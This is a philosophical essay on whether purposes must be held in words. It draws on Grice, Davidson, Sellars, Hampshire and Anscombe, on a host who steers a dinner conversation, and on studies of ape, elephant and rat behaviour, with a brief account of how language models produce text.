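# Whether Intentions Need Words: Purpose and Speech in People and in Language Models

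## What is an intention, and what would it mean for one to need words?

An intention is a state or pattern of purpose that directs what an agent does. A man who intends to catch the 8:15 train sets an alarm, skips breakfast and walks fast. Intentions also direct speech. People talk in order to inform someone, borrow money or fill a silence. They seldom put the purpose into words before speaking, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether it must still be in words somewhere. The disagreement now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce fluent text, and researchers can partly read their inner workings. "Purpose" and "intention" mean the same thing here.

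The word "intention" is used in three ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates with its own writing. Its author intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, and is typing the words intentionally. Philosophers want one account that covers all three. Most of them take an intention to be a mental state that explains the action. A minority, inspired by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, hold that someone who intends to do something is already in the process of doing it, even if only barely. The phrase "state or pattern" is meant to leave room for both views.

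An intention also does not have to come before the act. People wave without planning to, so the American philosopher John Searle separated prospective intentions, about what a person will do, from intentions in action, about what the person is doing now. Intentions in action matter more here because most conversation is unplanned.

### Intention and intentionality

Philosophers use a similar word, "intentionality", for something much broader, the property of being about something. A belief about South Bend, Indiana, has this property. So do the lines on a map of the town and the needle of a gas gauge, which are examples from Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, loves and intentions all have targets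 in this sense, but intentions play a different part in bringing about actions.

"Intention" and "intentionality" are easy to confuse. Intentionality is the property of being about something, so a system with states about Paris has intentionality, but it may not have a purpose. A gas gauge, for example, is about the fuel in the tank but isn't trying to do anything.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

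Intentions differ from beliefs in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, while an intention works to make the world match it. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, summarises Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If both lists say "butter" but the basket holds margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams makes the same distinction with beer. If the fridge is empty, the belief that there is beer in it is wrong, but the intention to put beer in it is not mistaken, and that intention alters what the person does until the beer is there.

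The two lists can agree word for word, so what makes the shopper's list a guide to action must be what the shopper does with it, not its wording. This shows that words alone would not make an intention, though it doesn't show that an intention can exist without words.

Desires have the same direction of fit as intentions, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere. The usual answer, due to the American philosopher Michael Bratman, is that intending involves commitment. A woman may badly want her guests to go home but keep pouring the wine, with no intention of getting them to leave. Once she does intend it, she stops reconsidering the matter every few minutes and starts looking for a way to do it. Her intentions must also be consistent with each other. It is ordinary to want to be at a party and in bed at the same hour, but it is a mistake to intend both. Some philosophers still think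 that desires and beliefs about means can explain all this without a separate state of intending. The argument about words doesn't depend on whether they are right, since a desire that guides what someone says raises the same question.

### What a speaker means

Communication involves a more elaborate kind of intention. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, proposed that a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that very intention. This is a communicative intention. Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, reprints Grice's later version, which has three clauses. Take a remark that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* uses as an illustration: Anne says "I know where the keys are", let us suppose to a flatmate who is emptying drawers. On Grice's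 account she means it if she intends the following:

1. The flatmate is to come to believe that she knows where the keys are.
2. He is to recognise that she intends him to believe this.
3. He is to believe it partly because he recognises that she intends him to.

Grice used examples to argue for the extra clauses. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect its owner, satisfies the first clause. But he hasn't told the detective anything, and his scheme works only if the detective doesn't see what he is up to. Grice supported the third clause by comparing a photograph and a drawing that each show a man being too familiar with Mrs. X. Mr. X would draw the same conclusion from the photograph if he found it by accident. The drawing will persuade him only if he thinks the person showing it wants to inform him and wasn't just doodling.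 Grice therefore held that showing the drawing means something in his sense, while showing the photograph does not.

Speaks notes that critics question whether ordinary speakers have intentions this complicated, citing apparently normal communication in which the speaker seems to lack them. Harris would stop testing the clauses against intuitions about the word "mean" and study the psychological mechanisms that let people communicate, which makes the question partly experimental.

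Grice anticipated the worry. He denied that he was "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he thought explicitly formulated intentions "comparatively rare" in speech. In their absence, he argued, we judge what a speaker intends by what people normally convey with the expression and by context. When a man shouts for a pump at a fire, we can tell that he does not want a bicycle pump without supposing that he first ruled out bicycle pumps in a silent sentence. The utterance does not have to consist of words either. In Harris's example, a person could communicate by making a U-turn on a scooter.

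### The host

A woman has friends to dinner, one of whom is getting divorced. Whenever the talk drifts towards the divorce (someone mentions selling a house, or lawyers), she offers more potatoes, asks about a holiday in Portugal, or starts a story most of the table has heard. She does this six times in an evening. She never says to herself, aloud or silently, that she is keeping the conversation off the divorce.

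Even so, she seems to be doing it on purpose. The interruptions come at the right moments, and they differ but have the same effect. They also stop when the guest goes out to take a phone call.

Grice's definition fits each of the host's remarks but not her steering of the conversation. When she asks about Portugal, she intends her friend to recognise that she wants an answer about Portugal. She does not intend anyone to recognise that she is changing the subject, and it would be awkward if they did. Grice held that only a speaker's primary intention bears on what she means, so any further end she hopes to reach through it is not part of the meaning. We therefore have to ask separately whether the host needs words to mean something by a single remark and whether she needs them to have the continuing purpose that guides her choice of remarks.

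### Three things "needing words" could mean

Someone who thinks the host must have had words for her purpose might be defending any of these theses:

- The language requirement: a purpose can guide speech only if the speaker holds it in the words of a natural language such as English. Something like the sentence "keep them off the divorce" must have been at work in the host.
- The concept requirement: an agent must represent a purpose through concepts, in whatever code. The host has to think of the divorce as a divorce, and of talk as something that can move towards a topic or away from it, but she need not think any of this in English.
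- The expressibility requirement: only a being able to say what it is doing can have intentions. The host passes if she is able to answer the question "What are you doing?", whatever form her purpose took before anyone asked.

The concept requirement is weaker than the language requirement. A purpose held in English words presumably involves the concepts those words express, but a purpose could involve concepts without English. The language of thought hypothesis offers one way this could work. As Speaks describes it, the inner state of believing that grass is green has one part that represents grass and another that represents green, and the content of the whole comes from the parts. The state is structured like a sentence, but its parts need not belong to any language people speak. Other philosophers reject even the concept requirement. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an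 agent can have nonconceptual reasons for acting that are still its own, and more than a description of its neural machinery.

### In general, or every time

There is a further ambiguity, and I would guess that it causes more confusion than the other distinctions put together.

A creature might need language to have any intentions at all, or it might need to put each intention into words before acting on it. The first could be true without the second, just as a person has to learn the rules of chess before she can threaten a bishop but doesn't have to recite them at every move.

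The American philosopher Donald Davidson, the best-known defender of a link between thought and language, made the general claim. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, says that Davidson saw language as an "enabling condition" for beliefs, desires and the like, but would not deny these to a person who happens to be silent. By language he meant the ability to speak, to express one's thoughts and to understand other people. The host already had these abilities when she laid the table. Couto (2022) reads Davidson more cautiously, as claiming only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. On either reading, his claim allows that she had no sentence about the divorce in her head.

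Different evidence therefore bears on the two readings. An ape that acts on a plan would count against the general claim but would leave open how adult human speakers manage their conversations. The host, if the description of her is right, counts against the occasion-by-occasion claim but not against Davidson. Even if only speakers have intentions, it does not follow that an intention is a silent sentence. The expressibility requirement mentions saying, but it requires only the ability to put an intention into words, which a person can have without using.

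### Reportable, conscious, linguistic

The host never told herself what she was doing, but this proves less than it might seem to. A purpose is linguistic if the agent holds it in words, conscious if she is aware of it while it guides her actions, and reportable if she could state it when asked. People confuse these properties because they often occur together, but a purpose can have some of them without the others.

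Someone reaching for the salt may be fully aware of what she wants without any words passing through her mind. A driver who learned "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" may still be relying on the phrase twenty years later without noticing it, and introspection can't rule this out. Someone who thinks intentions require language can therefore reply that the host did have a sentence, but an unconscious one. This reply is coherent, and Klawitter reports in *Intentionality* that Searle also allowed for unconscious beliefs that are about things. But the defender must then explain what would show that the sentence was there, since the host's own impression no longer counts for or against it.

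Being able to report an intention is also different from having it in words. Many philosophers who follow Anscombe think that a person acting for a reason knows what she is doing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention stresses that such knowledge need not involve conscious belief. If a friend asks the host what she is doing, she may answer at once that she is keeping the conversation away from the divorce. She puts her intention into words because the friend asked, so her answer doesn't show that it was in words before.

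Such answers don't always come from memory, either. Grice imagined a man who plans to throw a letter in the dustbin but takes it to the post instead. When he realises what he is doing, with his hand raised, he may say that he didn't intend this at all, or that he supposes he must have been intending to post it. The second answer sounds like an inference from his own behaviour. Grice also thought that a philosopher who explains an obscure passage in his own work is sometimes deciding how readers should take it rather than recalling what he meant. The host's "I suppose I was changing the subject" could come from memory, inference or decision, so it is useful evidence of her purpose but not of the form that purpose took.

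### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The program cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the list for every position in the text, drawing on the positions before it. The list at one layer for one position is an activation, the model's internal state there. The network uses the last layer's list at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Later rounds can draw on the activations from earlier positions as well as on the newest token.

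The rules the network uses to turn text into probabilities emerge in training, as Williams explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast; nobody writes them. Developers have the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. A model with only this training will continue almost any kind of text, such as a recipe or a quarrel. To get an assistant that answers questions, developers train it further, typically on example conversations and then by reinforcing answers that score well with human or automatic judges. Many models also learn to write out reasoning for themselves before they answer.

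A purpose in such a system could therefore literally be in words, as a sentence in its written reasoning. It could also be in the activations, which are numbers that researchers can read and alter. Williams describes work in which statements a model treats as true and statements it treats as false produced activations in different regions. By pushing an activation from one region towards the other, researchers could get the model to respond as if Paris were not the capital of France. This result is about something like belief, which corresponds to the detective's list. Williams took up intentions partly because researchers had said less about whether anything inside a model works like the shopper's list.

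## Why have philosophers held that purposes depend on language?

Philosophers who connect purposes with language usually argue that a creature with no language could not have purposes at all. The host never told herself that she was keeping the conversation off the divorce, and few of these philosophers would claim that she had to in order to have that purpose. But their reasons differ, and so do their requirements for someone who, like the host, can talk.

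### No intention without belief

We explain what people do by citing what they want and what they believe. In Davidson's *Thought and Talk* (1975), a man raises his arm because he wants to attract a friend's attention. This explanation fails unless he believes that raising his arm will attract it. A person who intends to do something must also believe that she can, as Davidson points out in a later essay, *The Second Person*. The host presumably believes that a question about Portugal will get people talking about Portugal. Without that belief, it would be hard to say what she was trying to do by asking it.

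So if beliefs require language, intentions do as well. Davidson made his fullest case for this in *Rational Animals* (1982). In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who intends something has beliefs.
2. Anyone who has beliefs understands that a belief can be mistaken, and so has the concept of belief.
3. Only someone who communicates with others in a language can have that concept.
4. Therefore a creature without language has no beliefs and no intentions.

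Davidson introduces his argument with a story from the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in view, and asks whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in view. For a person these are different beliefs, and we could ask her which she holds. For the dog, Davidson can hardly make sense of the question. He also doubts that a dog can think of anything as a tree, because that would take many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn.

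Intentions raise the same difficulty. Davidson notes that someone can intend to bite the apple in her hand without intending to bite the only apple with a worm in it, even if they are the same apple. When a man takes an apple instead of a pear, he may be choosing the red one, the one on his left or the one he thinks costs more. Repeating the offer would make some of these more likely than others, but would leave open a lot that he could settle with a sentence.

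Davidson acknowledged that this proves little. It shows that we lack the evidence to draw fine distinctions among the thoughts of a creature that can't speak. The creature might still have thoughts, perhaps coarser than any English sentence we could use to describe them. Davidson wrote that these considerations suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

Davidson also rejected a quick argument that only speakers can have beliefs. On this argument, saying what Jones believes just means saying which sentence Jones would honestly utter. Davidson replied that nobody has to accept that definition. "Jones believes that snow is white" describes a state of mind, and nothing in the sentence's grammar rules out a creature without language being in that state. Similarly, we use the words "keep them off the divorce" to describe the host's purpose, but that is no evidence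 that her purpose contained those words.

Davidson agreed that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires works for dogs and frogs much as it does for people, and that we have no general alternative. But a person who knew nothing about weapons might find no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Her supposition would be justified but wrong, because the missile's movements are explained by what its builders wanted. Davidson admitted that animals are far more like us than missiles are, so the example shows only that we can successfully explain something by beliefs and desires without its having any. He declined to say whether computers are prevented from being rational only by their origin.

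### The missing coin

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second and third steps. Davidson supports the second with an example of surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, empty the pocket and find no coin. You could be startled without thinking much. But to be surprised, he argues, you have to notice a contrast between what you believed and what you now believe, and that requires a belief about a belief, namely that your earlier one was false. He claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind, not that all thinking is self-conscious.

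Davidson tried the idea on the philosopher Donald Weiss's case of Arthur, a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets another creature. One day Arthur heats a new kind of metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson thought Weiss's vocabulary begged the question, but he agreed that if Arthur really was surprised, he had beliefs and had thought about them.

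But being wrong is different from finding out that one was wrong. An animal might expect food behind a door, find none and start looking elsewhere. It would have corrected a mistake, though it isn't obvious that it would also have needed the thought "I was mistaken". Davidson would say that it had merely learned to respond differently, since he allows that creatures without beliefs can discriminate, generalise and change their behaviour in ways that keep them alive. But he then needs a reason for not calling the animal's state a belief, given that it guided action and changed when it turned out to be false. His appeal to surprise gives him one only if we already agree that correcting a mistake without reflecting on it is not enough for belief.

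The third step is weaker still. To understand what someone says, a hearer must allow that the speaker may believe something false, so people who communicate have the distinction between what someone believes and what is the case. Davidson used an analogy to explain why nobody else could have it. A person bolted to the ground can tell the direction of a distant object but not how far away it is, because measuring the distance takes a second position and a base line between the two. Creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it have such a base line, and from it they get the idea of an object that is the way it is whatever either of them thinks. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove that this is the only way to get the idea: "I confess I do not know how to show this".

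The analogy may even suggest another route, one that needs no companion. Someone who isn't bolted down can get a second position by walking a few steps. A solitary creature that sees a thing from two places, or sees it and then touches it, also has two perspectives that can disagree. Perhaps these would never give it the idea of objective truth, but that needs an argument.

Later critics have questioned the same steps. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) describes Davidson's defence of both as "overly compressed and unconvincing", and the philosopher Roger Fellows's attempt to supply better arguments as unpersuasive. In *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, Gauker (2025) objects to the view of communication behind Davidson's argument, that a hearer communicates by working out what the speaker's words mean. Gauker thinks that people cooperate through language at a more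 basic level, which can rest on thinking in images, and that talk about meaning arises later, to regulate the practice. If so, a creature might join in conversation without the idea of truth and error that Davidson's argument needs.

Davidson agreed that a creature could use words without grasping the difference between what someone believes and what is so. He wrote that small children who say "mama" and "dog" at first don't grasp this difference, and he counted their words as preliminaries to talk and thought. He required the understanding that full communication involves, not just the use of words.

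Even if every step is sound, the conclusion is only about which creatures can have intentions, as Davidson made explicit. He did not hold that each thought depends on a sentence that expresses it, and he saw no reason to believe that we can't think what we can't say. *Thought and Talk* leaves room for thoughts that have no words in the speaker's language. He adds in *The Second Person* that intention requires no attention or reflection, and that people do not usually arrive at it by conscious reasoning. His argument therefore gives no support to the language requirement. It would establish two other requirements, both of which the host satisfies. One is the concept requirement, since anyone who intends anything would need at least the concept of belief. The other is a loose version of the expressibility requirement, on which an agent must be able to express many of its thoughts but perhaps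 not the intention in question.

### Thinking as silent speech

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars came closer to saying that there is a sentence in the host's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he proposed that our concepts of mental states are like the concepts of a scientific theory. Physicists have often understood things too small to see by modelling them on things they could see. Sellars thought we understand thoughts in the same way, by modelling them on speech.

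Sellars had in mind a special kind of speech, which he calls thinking-out-loud in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974). A person thinking out loud says what she thinks as she thinks it, with no audience to inform or persuade. Sellars then constructs a theory, Verbal Behaviourism, on which human thinking is nothing more than this. On this theory, to think that it is raining is to say "It is raining", or to be on the verge of saying it, and children who learn to keep their thoughts to themselves acquire something like a general on-off switch for thinking-out-loud. Sellars calls the theory radically oversimplified, but he expects it to help clear up some central questions about language.

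Sellars places purposes where language leads to action. A speaker thinks "I will now raise my hand", and her hand goes up. In other writings he uses "shall" for such thoughts. An intention is a thought of the form "I shall do this", and a volition, the thought that sets off the act, has the form "I shall do this now". Neither is a prediction. Learning the language includes learning to act on such words, so if someone kept saying "I will now raise my hand" but left her hand in her lap, we would doubt that she understood what she was saying.

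Sellars denies that volitions are actions, and this saves his account from a regress. If we always spoke on purpose, and a purpose were always something we said, aloud or silently, we would need to say one purpose before we could say the next, and nobody could ever begin. A person can decide to look in the next room, but she can't decide to take there to be a burglar in it, or decide to have a volition. Such thoughts occur in people whose training has made them likely to have them at the right moments. Sellars calls behaviour that arises in this way pattern-governed. So even on the theory that ties purpose most closely to speech, some words must occur without a purpose.

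The simple theory can account for each of the host's remarks taken singly. Sellars allows that people speak on purpose, as when someone thinks "I will say that two and two make four" and then says it. The host could likewise think "I'll ask about Portugal" and ask. But to link the potatoes, the holiday and the old story, she would need a more general thought, "I shall keep them off the divorce", and she would have to be on the verge of saying it. At the dinner table, this is the last thing she is inclined to say. Sellars could answer that her inclination is there but blocked, and that she might have muttered the words if she had been alone in the kitchen. That answer protects the theory, but a blocked readiness to utter a sentence is not yet a sentence, and it looks more like a purpose that she would know how to put into words.

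Sellars's considered view was that a detailed psychology would need inner episodes that are "verbal" only by analogy. Such an analogy holds in some respects and not others, just as gas molecules bounce like billiard balls but don't share their colours. For Sellars, thought resembles speech in its function, meaning what prompts a thought, what follows from it and what it leads the thinker to do. He distinguishes this function from the material that performs it, and he complains that the traditional idea of thought as inner speech blurs the two. An "I shall" thought is then any state that does in reasoning and action what the sentence "I shall" does in candid speech, whether or not that state is in English.

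The considered view supports the concept requirement, since a state that enters into inferences as a sentence does must have something like a sentence's conceptual content. It doesn't support the language requirement, and it is less clear whether it shows that only speakers can have purposes. We may need speech to understand what thoughts are, but that doesn't mean thoughts need speech to exist. Similarly, billiard balls can help us understand molecules, but molecules would exist without them. Davidson noted against Sellars that the similar structures of thoughts and sentences give neither priority. To reach the stronger conclusion, Sellars has to add that people become able to think by learning to talk, which is partly a question about how children develop.

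Sellars's choice of thinking-out-loud as his model is also somewhat odd. Gauker complains that Sellars bases thought on speech addressed to nobody and so never explains how people communicate. This makes the host a hard case for Sellars, because she says everything for its effect on other people and chooses it to fit what they have just said, whereas thinking-out-loud has no such aim.

### Announcing what one will do

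The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire put the expressibility requirement most bluntly. In *Thought and Action* (1959), he held that it is senseless to attribute intentions to an animal that has no means of reflecting on its future behaviour and announcing it to itself or to others. He thought such an animal has no hidden intentions for us to discover, unlike a man who could tell us his plans but keeps them secret. Hacker's tribute, also called *Thought and Action* (2005), places such claims within Hampshire's larger account of human agency, which describes how perception and action are interwoven and what it is for people to know their own minds.

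The claim is most plausible for plans. Suppose that on Monday the host resolved to keep Saturday's dinner off the subject of the divorce. She may do nothing on Monday that she wouldn't have done without the resolution. Her ability to tell us about it, or to remind herself of it, helps a great deal to make it true that she has made one. If she had no way to express it, it would be hard to say what her resolution about Saturday consisted in on Monday.

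The claim that purposes depend on language is much less plausible for what an agent is doing now. By Saturday evening, the host's purpose shows in when she interrupts and what she interrupts with. Hurley argues that behaviour can be organised in this way without any conceptualised reasons. An agent that can separate its ends from its means can try another way to reach the same end when its first attempt fails. Its response to what it perceives also depends on what it intends, so the same perception can lead to different responses. That seems enough for the question "What is it trying to do?" to apply to the agent. Hampshire would need to explain why an agent that can't announce an end doesn't have one, even when it keeps adjusting its behaviour to reach the same result.

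Even if he could, the host would pass Hampshire's test, because she could have told a friend in the kitchen what she was doing. His claim doesn't require that she did.

### The pump and the cat

Two years before Hampshire's book, Anscombe gave language a central place in her account of intention and reached a different view of animals from his. In *Intention* (1957), she defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not have this sense if the answer is "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled", which gives a cause and not a reason for acting. A person can also reject the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that".

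This last answer matters because a single action has many true descriptions, and the agent may know about some of them and not others. Anscombe imagines a man working a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing the supply of a house and poisoning the people who live there. He does each of these things in order to do the next. He is also doing other things with the handle that aren't part of this series. Frey (2023) asks which of the many true descriptions of an action count as intentional, and stresses that for Anscombe this isn't a private matter, since other people can usually see what someone intends and can ask when they are unsure. Anscombe also considers a man who knows the water is poisoned but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. By her definition, this answer would mean he didn't intend the poisoning, and she goes on to ask whether people can settle what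 they intend just by saying so.

The host's actions have the same structure. She asks about Portugal to change the subject, and she changes the subject to spare her friend. On Anscombe's view, these steps describe an order among the things the host is doing, not a train of thought. In *Intention*, Anscombe argues that calling an action intentional does not attribute to it an extra feature that was present when the agent acted, and that we go wrong if we look for the real intention in an inner event that starts the movement. She finds it absurd to set out a person's practical reasoning in full as though it recorded what went on in his mind.

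Anscombe nevertheless held that human agents must know what they are doing, and be able to say what it is, without observing it. According to Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, she meant that they must be able to give the relevant descriptions themselves. This looks like the expressibility requirement, so one would expect her to conclude that animals have no intentions.

Anscombe thought a cat can have an intention without any way of expressing it, a combination that Hampshire thought made no sense. When a cat crouches and slinks along with its eye fixed on a bird, we say it is stalking the bird. As Marcus reports, Anscombe thought two things justify us in saying this. One is that we can give a larger description of what the cat is doing in making those movements, just as we can for the man at the pump. The other is that the cat perceives the bird and does something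 further if it catches the bird. Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, notes that she even criticised Wittgenstein for speaking of the "natural expression of an intention". For her, an expression of intention is always conventional, so the cat's stalking isn't one.

Anscombe also suggested that people resist this because they suppose the description under which an action is intentional must somehow be written inside the agent. That supposition is very close to the language requirement, and without it the host is easier to understand. "Keeping them off the divorce" describes what she is doing. It is the right description because it shows how her remarks fit together and because she could give it herself, and both can be true without the description being written inside her.

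But Marcus finds the diagnosis odd coming from Anscombe. She held that people can have an intention only if they can express it, so the puzzle about cats doesn't depend on the picture of inner writing. If expressibility is essential to intention in people, why not in cats?

### Purposes that can wait

A recent answer is that language changes what intention is in creatures that can speak. Marcus takes the general idea from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who proposed that the capacity for speech transforms animal agency rather than merely adding to it. Gustafsson reads Anscombe this way. On his reading, biological norms and circumstances settle what a speechless animal intends, while people use language to set goals for themselves. Only human intention is then essentially linguistic, but the word "intention" is more than a pun when we apply it to both people and animals.

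Marcus argues that animals, like people, know what they are doing, so self-knowledge can't be the difference between them. A cat stalking a bird takes a route that keeps it out of the bird's sight, and slinks when it could scramble, because it is stalking. Acting in the light of a fact requires knowing it, he argues, so the cat must know that it is stalking. By contrast, the heart's right ventricle has the job of pumping blood to the lungs and can fail at it, but it doesn't act from knowledge of what it is doing.

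Davidson would not accept this, because a missile also picks its route in response to what its sensors detect, and he thought a missile knew nothing. Marcus can reply that the cat knows something because it perceives the bird, but the two disagree about whether a creature without language knows anything. The ventricle example doesn't settle that disagreement, because a ventricle perceives nothing.

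Marcus's own account of the difference depends less on that dispute. A person can decide to catch a mouse and do nothing about it until next week. Marcus thinks a cat can't, because its aim exists only in what it does, including waiting and hiding. A cat held back from a mouse still has its aim, since it struggles or gets ready to pounce. In his view, human intentions are judgments that something is to be done, and a judgment can last while the person thinks about other things. If Marcus is right, Hampshire's point holds for Monday's resolution, but Hampshire was wrong to extend it to everything an animal does.

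The difference also affects how purposes fail. Someone who intends an end will normally intend whatever she believes is necessary for it, but the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out that rage, grief or distraction can prevent this. Marcus gives a related example of a professor who learns that school is cancelled but keeps packing the children's lunches while brooding about the closure. Similarly, the host might ask her friend in an unguarded moment who is getting the house, then wince because she still meant to avoid the subject. For Marcus, the cat's means and end hold together differently, because its intention is present in the action itself. If the cat stops stalking in every sense, including lying in wait, it has no standing purpose left that it could fail to act on.

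On this reading, the expressibility requirement holds for the kind of intention that people have, but not for all intentions. The host's purpose is of the human kind. When her friend goes out to take a phone call, she stops steering the conversation and joins in whatever the others are talking about, without watching for a chance to steer it again. If lawyers come up once her friend is back, she will reach for the potatoes, and she can keep this purpose in the meantime without a sentence running through her head. Marcus credits language with making such purposes possible, but his contrast with the cat strictly requires only some way of keeping a goal while not acting on it, and a creature might do that in a code that nobody speaks.

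## Do animals, infants and people without language act on intentions?

Researchers can't ask an ape or a baby what it is trying to do, so they watch what it does when its first attempt fails. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* recounts how primatologists borrowed criteria that developmental psychologists had worked out for infants who couldn't yet talk. A gesture counts as intentional if the animal makes it to someone who can perceive it, waits for a response, tries again if none comes and stops when it gets what it wanted. *Elephant gestural communication during agonistic interactions* counts an elephant as waiting only if it pauses for at least a second, keeps looking at the other elephant and does nothing else.

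A gesture that meets these criteria shows at most that the animal wants somebody to do something. It doesn't show that the animal wants anyone to know or believe anything, let alone to recognise its intention, as Grice's account of meaning requires.

### Apes that try again

Cartmill and Byrne (2007), in *Orangutans Modify Their Gestural Signaling According to Their Audience's Comprehension*, tested six female orangutans at two zoos. A keeper sat facing each orangutan with two dishes out of her reach. One held a food she liked, such as bananas, and the other a food she usually ignored, such as celery. The keeper did nothing for 30 seconds while she gestured through the bars. He then gave her all the bananas, half of them or the celery, and sat still for another minute. Each orangutan went through all three versions once.

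Five of the six stopped gesturing when they got everything, and the sixth made one more attempt. When they got half, they tended to repeat gestures they had already used. When they got the celery, they dropped those gestures and tried new ones, often using each only once. Cartmill and Byrne compare this to charades, where a player repeats a mime if her team's guess is close and switches to another if it is far off. Mounting frustration is a poor explanation, because the gaps between gestures grew longer during the 30 seconds before any food arrived.

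Wild chimpanzees gesture to each other for particular ends. In *The Meanings of Chimpanzee Gestures*, Hobaiter and Byrne (2014) recorded 4,531 gestures in a Ugandan community and inferred the purpose of each from what made the chimpanzee stop gesturing. If a chimpanzee scratches itself loudly until a companion starts grooming it, the scratch probably meant "groom me". The chimpanzees used at least 66 kinds of gesture to get only 19 kinds of result. Different gestures could serve the same purpose, and most served more than one. In *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, Tomasello and Call treat this lack of one-to-one matching as evidence of flexible use, since each act in a fixed display has its own function.

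Hobaiter and Byrne's method can detect only requests. A chimpanzee that just wanted to show something to another might be satisfied even if the other did nothing, and there would be no result to record.

Byrne, Cartmill and colleagues (2017), in *Great ape gestures*, argue that apes inherit most of their gestures. Ape bodies could produce more than a thousand different gestures, yet gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees use largely overlapping sets. But an animal can use an inherited gesture on purpose. The same review describes a gorilla who liked to surprise a reluctant playmate. Her "play face" gave her away and she apparently couldn't suppress it, so she deliberately hid it or wiped it off with her hand as she approached.

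The criteria give a less clear result for animals other than apes. In *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication* (2025), Eleuteri, Bates and colleagues adapted the orangutan experiment for 17 semi-captive elephants in Zimbabwe, using a tray of apples and an empty tray. The elephants made 38 kinds of gesture, and only one elephant gestured after the experimenter had left, and it did so only once. They gestured more after receiving one apple than after receiving all of them. But after the empty tray they gestured about as little as after receiving all the apples, which Eleuteri and her colleagues had not predicted.

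They suggest that the elephants took the empty tray as a refusal, since handlers usually ignore begging and order the elephants to stop. This is plausible, because people with a purpose also give up when they think they won't succeed. But if so, an animal's failure to persist is weak evidence that it had no purpose.

### Purpose or trained habit?

Keepers may have trained these animals without meaning to. Zoo orangutans get food by hand for years, and one might learn, without having any goal in mind, that repeating a gesture works after it is given half a banana and that a new gesture works after it is given celery. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production* concedes that learned habits could explain why an animal meets any single criterion. For example, an animal that seems to check for an audience may only have learned to gesture when it can see a face. The paper recommends looking for several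 criteria at once, which makes an explanation by habit more complicated but doesn't rule it out, since an animal could have learned several such rules.

Psychologists have a sharper test for rats, which Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. On a separate occasion, the experimenter gives it pellets together with an injection that makes it sick.
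3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

Many rats then press less, even though pressing has never made them ill. If training had only given them a tendency to press, they should press as much as before. Bouton concludes that such a rat remembers what pressing produces and presses only if it wants the result. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a similar effect in briefly trained mice, which pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had been working for.

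The test also detects habits. After long practice, some rats keep pressing for pellets they would refuse to eat. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough. In another experiment, pellets were available only while a tone was on, and the rats earned one during only about half the tones. These rats still pressed for the sake of the pellet after more than a thousand rewarded presses. Pressing seems to become a habit when the reward is predictable.

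This gives some reason to think that the orangutans' gestures were not habits. Cartmill and Byrne mention that keepers do not respond to most of these gestures in daily life, so the reward is unpredictable. But the argument is only an analogy, because their experiment did not include a test with no food on offer after changing how much the orangutans wanted the bananas.

A negative result on the rat test is also weaker evidence than a positive one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the experimenter fails to spoil the reward, an action done to get it will look like a habit.

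A trained act can therefore be purposeful, as long as the goal still controls it. The rat learned from training that pressing the lever brings pellets, and the host must have learned somewhere that a question about holidays changes the subject.

Unlike Davidson's missile, the rat combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Davidson could call the change in its behaviour mere learning, but nobody trained it to press less. The behaviour doesn't support denying that the rat has beliefs, so he would have to base that denial on his claim that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief.

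In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill reaches the more moderate conclusion that there must be at least two kinds of purposive action. Philosophers usually divide behaviour into responses explained by associations and purposive actions explained by an agent's reasons, but Butterfill argues that neither model fits every case.
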